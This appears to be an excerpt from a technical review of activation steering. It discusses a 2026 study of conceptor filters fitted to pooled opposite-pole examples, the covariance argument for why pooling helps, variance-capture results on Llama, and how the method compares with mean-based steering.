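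*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between filtering and adding. It also tests two ways of choosing the examples used to fit a filter, on five models including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Filters fitted to examples of opposite poles strengthened the evidence for both poles more consistently than filters fitted to examples with and without a concept.

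The reason for pooling the poles appears in the covariance of the pooled examples. If the poles have covariances $R_+$ and $R_-$, equal weight, and means that differ by $\delta$, the pooled covariance is

$$\tfrac12R_++\tfrac12R_-+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

The last term contains the difference of means, which is missing from a filter fitted to one pole around its own mean. On Llama, 20 directions from the pooled sentiment examples captured 84.6% of the contrast in a new group of texts, compared with about 76% for either pole alone. When the researchers measured each pole from a shared centre, which restores the offset between them, either pole alone captured slightly more than the pooled set. The difference of means evidently accounts for much of pooling's advantage.

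Replies steered with conceptor filters beat unsteered replies more often than replies steered with three methods based on means did. This comparison doesn't show how conceptor filters would do against prompting, the strongest steering method in AxBench.
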